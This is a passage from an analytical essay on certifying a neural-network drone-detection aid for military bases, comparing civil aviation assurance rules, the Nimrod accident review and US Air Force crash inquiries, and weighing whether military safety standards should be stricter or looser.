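Civil practice still allows two ways to use a neural network. One is to develop the function that uses it to level C, provided an independent function developed to level A also guards against the catastrophe. For the aid, that second function would have to recognise crewed aircraft without a neural network. Checking for a civil identification signal would help, but it would miss a light aircraft with a broken transmitter.

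The team's other option is to use the alarm-only version suggested earlier. A wrong alarm would add work and confusion but would not include an instruction to shoot, so this failure might qualify for level C. The team would still have to consider missed drones, and the draft standard would not help it protect the aid against an enemy.

### What civilian rules take for granted

Civilian engineers multiply failure probabilities because most faults occur at random. Suppose a drone-detection aid is blind for 1 per cent of each month while its computer restarts. If 30 drones arrive at random times each month, the aid misses one every three or four months on average. If the enemy learns the restart schedule, the aid could miss all 30 in a single month. One jammer can also disable two radios that would almost never fail together by accident. Military engineers who use the civilian method therefore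 have to identify which of the failures they treat as independent an enemy could cause at once.

This objection applies more to some functions than to others. In its white paper, the European Defence Agency argues that deception is a very remote concern for basic skills that military AI still lacks, such as driving across country without satellite navigation. Civilian methods probably transfer well to a supply truck on its own side's roads, but they transfer badly to a network that identifies drones, because the enemy is trying to influence the result.

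Civilian systems also accumulate experience faster. A thousand airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year produce three million hours of similar use. Fifty bases that each see ten crewed aircraft a month produce 6,000 relevant approaches a year, and the drones among the other objects keep changing. The European Defence Agency expects AI to shift effort from assurance during development towards checks while a system runs, a shift that makes even more sense when past use is a poor guide.

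The National Academies committee found that commercial systems for monitoring and retraining models often assume a constant, fast connection, which units near the front may not have. It concluded that some units would need computers and trained staff to retrain and retest models in the field. In 2023 it knew of no off-the-shelf product that could support this. Retraining at the front would also divide the evidence among many versions of a model, since each of 50 bases could soon have its own.

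Civil aviation also benefits from public crash reports, which let every airline that flies the same type of aircraft learn from a crash. A military base whose aid mislabels a helicopter may have good reason not to publish the details, but it could still tell the other 49 bases. Armed forces lose much of the benefit of incident reporting when secrecy keeps reports from their own units and allies as well as from the enemy.

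Armed forces can separate a system's approver from its operator even in wartime. This only requires an approving organisation whose head does not answer to the people who want the system, an arrangement military aviation has already tried.

### What military airworthiness already borrows

Military aircraft fall outside the Chicago Convention but share airspace with airliners, and the convention requires states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate military ones. European defence ministries have written common airworthiness requirements modelled on the EU's civil rules. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions a partnership with the European Defence Agency and a technical cooperation agreement with NATO, so military engineers can influence civil standards such as ED-324.

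On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractor had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. In response, Britain's Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the units that operate the aircraft and the project teams that buy them.

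The Nimrod case is evidence against relying on assurance cases that nobody reads critically. It also suggests that an armed force can create a credible approver inside its own ministry if that approver has a separate chain of command and the power to stop a project. Neither Britain nor the United States has such a regulator for military AI. A ministry could extend the aviation authority's powers to systems like the aid, which endanger aircraft but are not part of them.

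US Air Force crash investigations offer another model. After a serious crash, the Air Force usually runs two inquiries. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak freely, and its report stays restricted. A separate accident board gathers evidence for release to the public. If the aid contributed to a shootdown, two similar inquiries would let engineers discuss its weaknesses in private while families received an account of what happened. Both boards belong to the Air Force, so they are less independent than civilian investigators.

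### Whether military standards should be higher or lower

People who want higher standards for the military argue first that those at risk don't benefit from the system. Passengers choose to fly and benefit from the flight, but people in a light aircraft near the base get nothing from the aid. A small error rate also matters more when many units use one system. If 50 bases each see ten crewed aircraft a month, an error rate of one in 1,000 leads to six wrong recommendations to fire every year. If commanders catch nine in ten, a crewed aircraft is shot down about every 20 months. An enemy will look for ways to cause such mistakes, and a mistaken shot at a neutral state's aircraft could widen a war.

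Others argue that armed forces must accept more risk because doing without a system is dangerous too. An airline can cancel a flight in bad weather, but a base can't choose when it is attacked. Military aviation already accepts more risk than civil aviation. Britain's design target for losing a military aircraft, or killing someone aboard, through a technical fault is on the order of one in a million flying hours, about ten times the one in ten million that civil regulators allowed for all the systems of an airliner. They say that holding the drone-detection aid to one in a billion would keep it out of service indefinitely and let through drones it might have detected.

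The second argument holds for risks that a force takes to protect itself. If the new model misses one drone in ten and the old one misses three in ten, soldiers are safer with the new one, even though no civil regulator would certify a device with that miss rate. The argument is a poor reason to loosen the limit on shooting at crewed aircraft, because other people bear most of that risk. The case for higher standards is strongest there, though requiring a rate that nobody could ever demonstrate would be a mistake.

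A ministry can often reduce the danger to outsiders without a better model. If it closes the airspace around the base to civil traffic and requires its own pilots to call ahead, the aid might judge one crewed aircraft a month instead of ten, which would cut the expected number of wrong recommendations by nine-tenths. In peacetime the ministry may be unable to close that airspace for long, but a base under little threat can also do without advice to fire. The original approval could include the limits for both conditions and the name of the official who may switch between them, much as it includes a medical device maker's planned changes.
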